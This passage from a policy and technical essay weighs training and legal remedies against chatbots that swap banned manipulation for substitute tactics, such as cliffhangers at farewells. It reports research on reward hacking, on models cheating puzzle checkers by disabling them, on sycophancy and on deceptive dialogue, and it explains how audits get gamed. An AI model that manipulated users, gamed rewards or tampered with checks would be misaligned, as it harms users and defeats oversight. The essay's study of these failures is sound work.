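Firm B's engineers could reduce substitution by changing how often the model uses cliffhangers before training, how much reward cliffhangers earn or how well the judge detects them. The table shows the share of farewells that are cliffhangers when each change is made separately to the earlier example, with the penalty on guilt kept at 0.50.

| Change | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 (stronger optimisation) |
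|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 96% |
| The judge recognises half of all cliffhanger wordings | 36% | 92% |
| Data filtering cuts the starting share from 5 to 0.5 percent | 10% | 68% |
| A cliffhanger earns the same reward as a plain goodbye, 0.50 | 5% | 5% |

Only the last change works equally well under stronger optimisation, because training no longer has any reason to favour cliffhangers.

### Taking the payoff out of the reward

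The simplest way for firm B to equalise the rewards is to stop rewarding session length. Nobody then has to list or recognise cliffhangers, and tactics not yet thought of are no longer rewarded either. Cliffhangers return to about 5 percent rather than zero, because the model already used them before this training.

The firm has to remove the reward for engagement from every stage of development. If it rewards the model for bringing users back the next day, or picks the finished version with the longest user sessions, cliffhangers may still spread.

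This remedy has a drawback, because people also stay longer with a chatbot that helps them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on a prediction of how often users would give its replies a "Love" reaction. These reactions correlated with long-term retention, and across ten past updates the predicted rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. A team that stopped using this signal would lose a good forecast of whether users will like an update. But the paper warns that the signal mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

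Companies also have a commercial reason to train on users' behaviour. In live tests of a video recommender, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that doing so raised time in the app by 0.3 percent and watch time by 0.6 percent. The report argues that such signals reduce the risk of a model gaming its reward, because they reflect what users actually prefer. They do avoid the errors of a model that guesses at users' preferences, but they don't prevent manipulation, because users who stay for a cliffhanger still add to the measured watch time.

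A developer that wants to keep the signal can try to subtract only the part that pays for bad behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with users' false beliefs more often than it did before. They start from the same formula for the final shares as the worked example. In that example's notation, the penalty is

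λ = β × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing replies the model would have given before training, and *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, the model needs no penalty.

Firm B could treat guilt and cliffhangers as one category and apply this penalty to both instead of penalizing guilt alone. The ratio would be about 37 and the penalty about 0.18. Manipulation would fall back to its pre-training level of 10 percent of farewells, with guilt making up about 7 points and cliffhangers 3. A penalty of 0.18 on both tactics would therefore reduce manipulation more than a penalty of 0.50 on guilt alone.

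Shapira and colleagues also tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set led to more agreement, while on the others it led to less. If firm B's reward came from a learned model, its engineers could score a batch of cliffhangers and plain goodbyes in the same way, and find out whether the cliffhangers scored higher before training made them more common.

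But this penalty needs a detector for the whole category, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it. They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, since people may prefer a reply that confirms their own mistake. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, so having other people rate the replies might help.

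### Penalising effects instead of tactics

A developer can also penalize bad results on an effect measure during training, which doesn't require a list of tactics. Researchers first tried to build such measures into the training of recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the concern that a recommender can raise engagement by changing people's tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. It proposes scoring each item against three sets of tastes: the user's current tastes, those she started with, and those she would have developed with a random feed. A video that she likes only because the feed has changed her tastes scores well against the first set and badly against the other two.

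In tests on simulated users, ordinary reinforcement learning pushed most users' tastes toward the same spot. The version with all three scores kept tastes much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but engagement fell by about 30 percent.

The method requires the developer to know how people choose given their tastes, which nobody can observe directly. The developer must also decide which changes in taste are safe. The method could penalize a feed that gradually taught someone to love opera, even if she was glad of it. When Carroll and colleagues estimated changes in taste from past behaviour, as a real company would have to, they still ranked the recommenders correctly. But the estimates overrated the recommender trained only for engagement, giving it an overall score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

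Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for causing a change instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like, as with someone's political beliefs. They calculate the training reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

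In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the program calculates the reward as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

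Firm B could treat the user's curiosity as delicate and a plain goodbye as the default. Training would then give a cliffhanger no credit for the minutes gained by making her curious, but it could still give some credit to a reply that was useful to her.

To calculate this, the firm would need a causal model it could simulate, because experiments generally can't isolate these effects over several steps. The approach also assumes that the delicate part is stable, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed unless something is aiming at it. That assumption failed in one of the researchers' own tests, a simulated news recommender. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

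More recently, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception in conversation by its effect on the listener's beliefs. In one task, a model playing a seller tried to persuade another model to view a house, and the researchers measured how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. Across four tasks, this measure correlated with people's ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements and 0.61 for a count of false ones.

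The researchers then trained a small Llama model to mislead the buyer less. It scored 0.11 on the measure, compared with 0.49 for Meta's standard version, but its score for doing the seller's job was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. The label on that run suggests that the researchers rewarded the model only for not misleading the buyer, so the result doesn't show what happens when misleading people would increase the reward.

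Two other runs are more informative about that. A model rewarded only for doing the job scored 0.44 on misleading the buyer. A model that was also penalised for misleading scored 0.29 and did the job about equally well. But both did the job worse than the model had before training, so training had put little effective pressure on them to persuade.

The measure also requires a list of true facts to compare with the buyer's beliefs. There is no such list for a companion chatbot, and its cliffhangers mainly waste people's time.

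Relying on simulated listeners is a further weakness. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems, found that the manipulative tactics detected by existing methods did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved, which is a good reason to measure effects. But language models' predictions of the change in belief correlated with the real change at only about 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people, so a model trained against simulated users could learn to influence real users in ways the simulation barely penalizes. Measuring real users avoids this problem, but detecting small effects takes tens of thousands of people, far too many for scoring individual replies.

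### Widening or varying what the judge checks

A developer that can't measure effects can give its judge model more criteria to check. Many developers already train models with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks in each reply. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn to exploit rubrics for medical and science questions during training.

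Some of the exploitation came from the judge's mistakes. The researchers had three stronger models check criteria that, according to the training judge, a model had just begun to satisfy. With a weak judge, the share of these medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent, so a better judge is well worth the expense.

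The rest came from the rubric itself. Even after training with the strong judge, models that used the medical rubric rated the trained model's answers higher than the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models rated the original model's answers higher on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because people can list what a good answer should contain, but can't easily list every way an answer can go wrong. Rule-makers have the same difficulty when they list manipulative tactics.

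Broad principles avoid some of these gaps, but a model can satisfy them superficially. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards telling users to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can meet with a stock disclaimer. A chatbot trained to "respect the user's wish to leave" might say "Of course, go whenever you like" and then add a cliffhanger.

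Broad instructions without training can also have mixed results. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, benign instructions to DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced high-risk manipulation but made milder strategies, such as obfuscation, more common. If the figures are shares of all manipulation, part of that rise follows automatically from the fall in the high-risk share.

Another approach is to keep changing the criteria. Baldo and colleagues did this by adding penalties as new habits appeared. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead ignored a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not always earn a reward. They scored all replies to a given prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the scores comparable.

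The results were checked with a stronger judge that played no part in training. For science questions, the average score it gave late in training was 57.4 with half the criteria dropped and 50.4 with the full rubric. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

Their mathematics helps explain why. On average, dropout doesn't change how replies compare; it only adds noise. The noise is largest for replies whose advantage depends on a single criterion, so tricks are rewarded less reliably, but they are still rewarded. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria as a group.

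Dropout would do little for firm B. If the training program skipped the penalty on guilt half the time, guilt would lose 0.25 on average instead of 0.50. Guilt would still score below a plain goodbye, and cliffhangers would keep their full 0.65 because no criterion mentions them and dropout can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts, which could fill some gaps if a person or model can find them.

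### Filtering the data

Some developers try to remove bad examples before the model learns from them. *Countdown-Code* compares this with penalties. Its models receive a number puzzle and a program that checks the answer. They can edit both, so they can cheat by disabling the checker or changing the puzzle's target number.

The researchers first trained their models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2 percent cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of the models cheated 96 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions beforehand, that model hardly ever cheated, and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy.

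Penalties also brought cheating below 20 percent while honest performance kept improving, whereas a strict written instruction not to tamper stopped the cheating but reduced honest solutions to zero. The benefit of penalties carried over to other programming problems. On one set, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38 to 15 percent as the penalty grew.

Penalties had an advantage here that they would not have against manipulation. The researchers could check every answer exactly, and cheating always involved editing a file, so a simple comparison of files would reveal it. This left no undetected way to cheat that training could reinforce. No such comparison can show whether a farewell manipulates someone. Filtering also relied on an exact check, but the researchers had to run it only once.

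Clean data doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Another model in the study learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without training on any of the cheating examples. It cheated by changing the target number, while the model trained on the examples nearly always disabled the checker. Chatbots also train on a lot of manipulative human writing before any filtering begins. Filtering out most cliffhangers helps much less when optimisation is strong, as the opening table shows.

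Abdulhai and colleagues offer a rough comparison for influence. A seller trained on filtered conversations scored 0.25 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.37 for one trained on unfiltered conversations, and did the job just as well. A seller trained directly against misleading scored 0.11 but did the job less well.

### Keeping one measure out of training

Any of these remedies can fail unnoticed if the developer relies on the scores used in training. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs without dropout, the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. The stronger judge's score peaked at about 31 percent, roughly 240 steps into training, and then declined. If the researchers had seen only the training judge's score, they would have seen steady improvement for another 360 steps.

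An effect measure works as an audit because harmful versions of a chatbot usually score badly on it. Suppose firm B asks users the next day whether they wish they had left sooner. If the firm uses the answers only as an audit, frequent regret is a warning. If it trains the chatbot on them, the chatbot may stop using cliffhangers, or it may learn to use cliffhangers that leave people feeling that staying was their own idea. Both changes reduce reported regret, so a good score no longer shows which one happened.

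The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this point with the example of a £1 million prize for the first person who can say a certain phrase in French. If people know about the prize, those who don't speak French will look up the translation, so saying the phrase will no longer show that someone speaks French.

The post also considers the objection that an audit may be too weak to help. If only 1 percent of models are safe, and a safe model is twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, then a model that passes has only about a 2 percent chance of being safe. An audit therefore can't replace the other remedies, which make safe models more common.

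An audit also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each harmful version has a 5 percent chance of passing and firm B keeps making new versions until one passes, the chance that at least one of the first 20 harmful versions passes is 64 percent. The engineers are selecting for versions that pass the audit, even though they never trained on it.

A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out of it, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines what it can still measure. Firm B could reasonably train against simulated users, which are cheap, and reserve surveys and randomised tests of real users for the audit.

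The audit should cover the kinds of users and conversations that appeared in the model's training. The standard tests did not cover these, and they missed the booking chatbot's lies. Firm B would need to test farewells with the same user histories and memory features as the real product.

Developers can also test an audit by planting a fault. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they could tell when training began to exploit those biases. In a test run, Firm B could make its judge overrate some harmless habit, then see whether the audit caught the resulting change.

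### What a determined team could decline

A team that substitutes deliberately could avoid these remedies by continuing to reward session length, choosing an effect measure that cliffhangers don't affect, or leaving cliffhangers out of the rubric and the data filter. It could also adopt every remedy during training and then add cliffhangers through the system prompt, which the training reward doesn't control. An effect measure applied to the finished product could still detect those cliffhangers, but the team could skip it or ignore the result.

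## What deters deliberate substitution, and what works when the route is unknown?

A product team can ignore advice about reward signals, but it has to take fines into account. In the earlier invented calculation, cliffhangers stopped being profitable once the chance of a €35 million fine rose above 20 percent. Legal remedies can raise the chance above 20 percent or reduce what the team earns before anyone stops it. They can also apply to firm B, but only if they don't depend on anyone having planned the substitution.

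### A general clause behind the list

A general clause, like the one that backs up the EU's list of unfair commercial practices, puts firms at some risk of a fine for any manipulative tactic, even an unlisted one. If legislators write the clause in terms of a tactic's effect, it also covers firm B's cliffhangers.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of this choice, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. A list of tactics is therefore a set of rules, and a general clause is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

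A rule is worth writing if it will settle many cases. Suppose a regulator spends €500,000 studying cliffhangers before listing them, and each later case costs €10,000. Under a general clause, it spends nothing in advance but €60,000 on each case. Listing is cheaper if there are more than ten cases. Substitution makes that many cases less likely, because firms may drop a tactic soon after it is listed, and the regulator then has to study the replacement. Guilt lines are common enough to list, but a tactic that one app used for a month is better left to the general clause.

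Kaplow also expects conduct to follow rules more closely than standards when people can find out more cheaply what the rules require. A start-up told "no guilt at farewells" knows what to delete, but if the rule is "no manipulation" it has to pay a lawyer or guess, and a nervous firm will guess cautiously. The uncertainty that deters cliffhangers can therefore also lead firms to remove things users like. Suppose a harmless joke at the end of a conversation earns €2 million a year. A firm facing a €35 million fine will drop the joke once the chance of a mistaken fine passes about 6 percent.

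A regulator could set lower fines for conduct that only the clause forbids. But with a fine of €10 million, a firm would expect to profit from cliffhangers until the chance of being fined reached 70 percent. Advance rulings, in which a firm describes a feature and the regulator decides whether it is acceptable, protect harmless features while weakening deterrence less. The uncertainty also shrinks with time, because once the regulator publishes its first decision on cliffhangers, every other firm knows whether it can use them.

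### The argument for narrow safeguards

Alex Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that a broad "duty of care" to protect children is so vague that it would invite frivolous lawsuits. To avoid them, companies might cut off helpful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. That would be a loss, since chatbots are available at any hour and more than half of rural America is short of mental-health professionals. Ambrose prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms, such as a protocol for children who express suicidal thoughts, together with controls that let parents limit time, rewards or flattery.

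Ambrose also considers "sycophancy" too broad a term to ban, because one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them fawning. California's legislators somewhat tightened the wording of their chatbot bill. An earlier draft banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, while the final text refers to excessive praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

The industry is divided on how much new law it wants. OpenAI publicly supported the California bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The trade group TechNet, responding to a social media bill signed the same day, wanted lawmakers to enforce existing laws instead of passing new ones.

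Narrow safeguards suit the training route in one respect, because engineers can turn a precise rule into a penalty more easily than they can a duty of care. But they do little about substitution, since a parent can't switch off a tactic that nobody has named. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. He treats this as a reason to keep affirming language available, but the finding also explains why training on users' approval goes wrong.

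A rule can be precise without naming a tactic. California's act sets default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. These limits apply whichever tactic a chatbot uses to keep a child talking. Ambrose objects that government time limits are blunt, may face First Amendment challenges and are easy to evade with a second account. The limits also wouldn't stop a chatbot from using a cliffhanger to extend a session from ten minutes to fifty, or protect children from influence over what they believe or buy.

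### Faster lists and rules against avoidance

New York's attorney general can add some tactics to the state's list by regulation. A team profits from a new tactic only until the regulator bans it. In the earlier figures, a cliffhanger costs €1 million to develop and earns €6.25 million a year net of the expected fine, so the team recovers its money in about two months. Few regulators could notice a tactic, gather evidence and finish a regulation that quickly. Faster updates to the list would shorten users' exposure to each tactic, but they probably wouldn't stop teams from looking for the next one. At firm B, each new entry could lead to more unplanned substitution.

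Tax authorities have faced the same problem, and some countries now have rules against avoidance itself. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies to abusive arrangements if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of their main purposes. Such a rule might have applied to the firms that paid salaries in fine wine, even if the law had not listed wine.

A version for chatbots could forbid any product change if one of its main purposes was to keep the effect of a listed tactic without using it. Firm A's designer would have trouble denying that purpose, because she had a session-length target, wrote the cliffhanger just after removing the guilt lines, and tested whether users stayed. An authority wouldn't need her to admit it, since the British test depends on what it is reasonable to conclude. The rule would also make creative compliance less attractive, because a careful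 search of the list for gaps would become evidence against the team.

Firm B would escape the anti-avoidance rule, because its engineers' only change was to penalise guilt, and their purpose was to obey the law. An authority could attribute a purpose to the training process, much as the European Commission does when it interprets the AI Act. But it would then be judging what the system does, which would turn the anti-avoidance rule into a general clause. If the engineers later notice the cliffhangers and keep them because they make sessions longer, they have a purpose, and a rule that covers keeping a feature as well as introducing one would apply.

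### Whistleblowers and records

Suppose eight people at a company know why its farewells changed, and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one of them will. If a report leads to a fine, that is just above the probability at which cliffhangers stop being profitable. Legal protection makes each person more likely to report. It can also help expose knowing retention, since staff may notice a tactic they didn't plan.

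Whistleblower protection has to cover the conduct being reported. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires certain developers of advanced models to protect whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but a cliffhanger probably wouldn't count as a serious risk. The state's new chatbot act has no whistleblower section. Employment law often protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but a team that works around a list takes care to do nothing the list forbids. An employee would be safer reporting the team if a general clause or an anti-avoidance rule made its conduct illegal.

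Investigators then need records to check the report against. A useful record-keeping duty would cover reward signals and their weights, penalties, system prompts, the measure that decided each A/B test, and the alternatives the company rejected, all with dates. These records would show what happened at firm B as well as firm A.

A duty to keep records also makes a missing record more informative. In the earlier example, where documents revealed the plan in 40 percent of deliberate cases, finding none made the training route only 62 percent likely. If mandatory records raised that share to 90 percent, finding none would make the training route 91 percent likely. The 90 percent figure is optimistic, because a team can agree on a tactic without writing it down. But somebody still has to write the prompt or the training examples, and the team will usually want to run a test, and those steps can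 be recorded.

### What California's auditors must examine

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, combines several of these remedies. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that allows children to use its service must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must then take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it finds.

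The assessment starts from harms rather than tactics. These harms include physical and financial harm, and severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child". That wording could exclude harm that a chatbot does only to the most vulnerable 2 percent. An operator that tests its chatbot only with public benchmarks must justify doing so, which is sensible because standard tests missed the booking chatbot's lies.

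The act also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour toward children, such as discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. These duties apply whether or not anyone intended the behaviour.

Legislators also came close to including a general clause. The act defines a "dark pattern" by its effect, as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs users' autonomy, decision-making or choice, and a cliffhanger might fit that definition. But the act bans dark patterns only in the interface for its own safety features and controls, so the ban covers a hidden parental setting and not a manipulative farewell.

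Independent auditors must report on whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the act. Their report must include:

- the policies and practices meant to meet each requirement
- the measures adopted against risks to children, with documents showing how the operator tested them
- the internal controls behind the child safeguards and the limits on advertising and data use
- any material departures from the act, with an explanation
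- a detailed assessment of the internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them

Reward signals, A/B tests and session-length targets are not on this list. Auditors are entitled to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for their work, and the operator must keep that documentation while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. An auditor could argue that nobody can assess a safeguard against flattery without knowing whether training rewards flattery, but an operator could reply that the auditor's job is to check policies.

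The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots launched later, and then every two years. An extra audit is due before a substantial modification, but only if the operator's own risk assessment shows that the danger to children has increased. If the assessment missed that a chatbot had started using cliffhangers, up to two years could pass before an auditor could find it. Until 2032 the audit rules exempt operators with gross revenue below $500 million, which probably includes many companion-app companies.

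A related law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state from 2029. It bars them from auditing companies in which they have a compromising interest and protects auditors' employees from retaliation for whistleblowing, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told reporters that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". But operators will still write the risk assessments, which largely determine the risks an auditor examines.

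The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative called a registry premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. This worry is fair in the case of manipulation, because there is no standard measure of its effects.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million if it was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional. Families can also sue over some violations, but according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child.

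### Remedies that undermine one another

With a precise list, honest designers know what to remove and engineers have something to penalise, but a determined team can also see where the gaps are. Backing the list with a general clause makes those gaps less attractive. Replacing the list with a general clause would make things harder for firm B, because its engineers would have to teach a judge model to recognise "manipulation" in general.

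If companies are liable only for substitution they know about, they have a reason not to look for it, and heavy fines for planning it discourage them from writing things down. Investigators then lose evidence that they also need to understand unplanned substitution.

A regulator worried about stubborn teams might require every company to train its models against the official test for manipulation. Teams could then no longer decline that remedy, but the test would lose much of its value as an audit. The regulator could publish one measure for training and have auditors keep another secret. Companies would reasonably object to the secrecy. The regulator could partly address this by announcing what auditors will measure, such as spending or next-day regret, without revealing which users and conversations they will sample.

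### If the regulator can't identify the route

Suppose a regulator finds that a chatbot's farewells keep people longer than they later wish they had stayed, but can't tell whether a designer or a reward caused this. One proposal is to base liability on the effects, and penalties and remedies on the route. This goes further than the objective standard Ayres and Balkin propose, because a company could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

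The proposal assumes that the harm to users doesn't depend on whether the substitution was deliberate. Someone who stays up an hour late because of a cliffhanger loses the same sleep whether or not anybody planned it. People may resent a planned trick more, but that is better treated as a reason for a larger penalty.

The claim that effects are easier to prove than plans is more doubtful. In the earlier example, detecting a one-point change in renewals took about 39,000 users per group. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that design features cause emotional and relational harm across whole populations, partly because the technology is so new. If authorities had to prove that link from outside the company, liability for effects would rarely apply. Large companies have enough users to run these tests, so the law could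 require them to measure effects and show an auditor the results.

An effect alone isn't enough for liability, since a helpful chatbot also keeps people using it longer. The influence would also have to be harmful and manipulative, so authorities would still have to judge how a chatbot persuades people, although they wouldn't need a list of tactics.

Another premise is that the developer can prevent both deliberate and unplanned influence, because it writes the prompts, chooses the rewards and decides what to release. This is a good reason to make the developer give up what it earned, even if the influence was accidental, but a weaker reason to punish it for a tactic nobody could have foreseen.

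The remedy that keeps the influence from coming back depends on the route, because a fine can deter a designer but can't correct a reward signal. Most people also think a plan deserves more punishment than an accident. The proposal therefore calls for fines when a company planned the substitution and retraining when it was accidental. If a company knowingly keeps a substitute, the proposal adds a fine that grows from the day the company noticed it.

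A regulator that still can't identify the route can order a result, such as a maximum rate of cliffhangers per farewell, and let the company choose whether to edit its prompt or retrain its model. It can also forbid the company to use session length as a staff target, a training reward or a way to choose between versions. Firm A's designer and firm B's training process were both raising session length, so this order would remove both the designer's motive and the model's reward. The company might switch to a similar measure, such as daily visits, so the regulator should also check the result. A shutdown, which Boston 25 News mentions as a possible penalty in New York, would also work on either route, but users would lose everything good about the chatbot.

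### Testing the proposal on four companies

Firm A is liable because of what its cliffhangers did to users, and the designer's instruction justifies a fine. But the lower penalty for accidents gives firm A a reason to hide that instruction. In the earlier figures, a cliffhanger brings in €7 million after the cost of the redesign. Suppose the authority catches a quarter of such firms, makes each repay the €8 million it earned, and adds a €35 million fine if it can prove the firm planned the substitution. If it can prove this in 40 percent of the cases it catches, the expected cost to a firm is €5.5 million and the cliffhanger is still profitable. At 90 percent, the expected cost rises to about €9.9 million and the firm would do better to let users leave. The proposal therefore depends on the duty to keep records, and a company that destroys them should be fined as if it had planned the substitution.

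Firm B repays its gains and retrains the model without rewarding session length. It might also owe a smaller fine for carelessness, because the same reward had already produced the guilt lines. If its engineers had read a report on the cliffhangers and ignored it for six months, the firm would pay the fine for knowingly keeping them during those months.

Firm C studies its own chatbot, finds cliffhangers and reports them. In the earlier example of the incentive not to look, studying the chatbot cost less than not studying it only if the authorities would catch more than 42.5 percent of liable companies. If firm C also had to repay €5 million after reporting, that threshold would rise to 67.5 percent, which would discourage the honesty regulators need. Regulators could waive fines and repayments to the state for companies that report promptly and fix the problem by a deadline, while leaving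 users free to claim compensation. Making the study compulsory would help more, because a missing study is much easier for a regulator to detect than manipulation. The deadline should allow time for retraining, since a company that restores an earlier version of the model may find the same fault there, as reportedly happened with the version OpenAI restored.

Firm D has two engineers and rents its model from a large developer. It never asked for cliffhangers and can't retrain the model. California's act defines the operator as whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state, so firm D has to assess the risks, although its size exempts it from the audits until 2032. If liability depended only on effects, firm D would be liable for behavior it didn't create and has too few users to measure.

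A fairer version would divide liability according to what each company controls. Firm D would have to fix what it could by changing its prompt, filtering farewells or switching to another model. If the cliffhangers also appeared without firm D's prompt, or in other companies' apps, the developer would have to retrain the model and bear most of the cost. Firm D could rely on the developer's measurements as long as it used the model as the developer had tested it. It would lose that protection if it ran its own A/B tests and kept whichever prompt held users longest.
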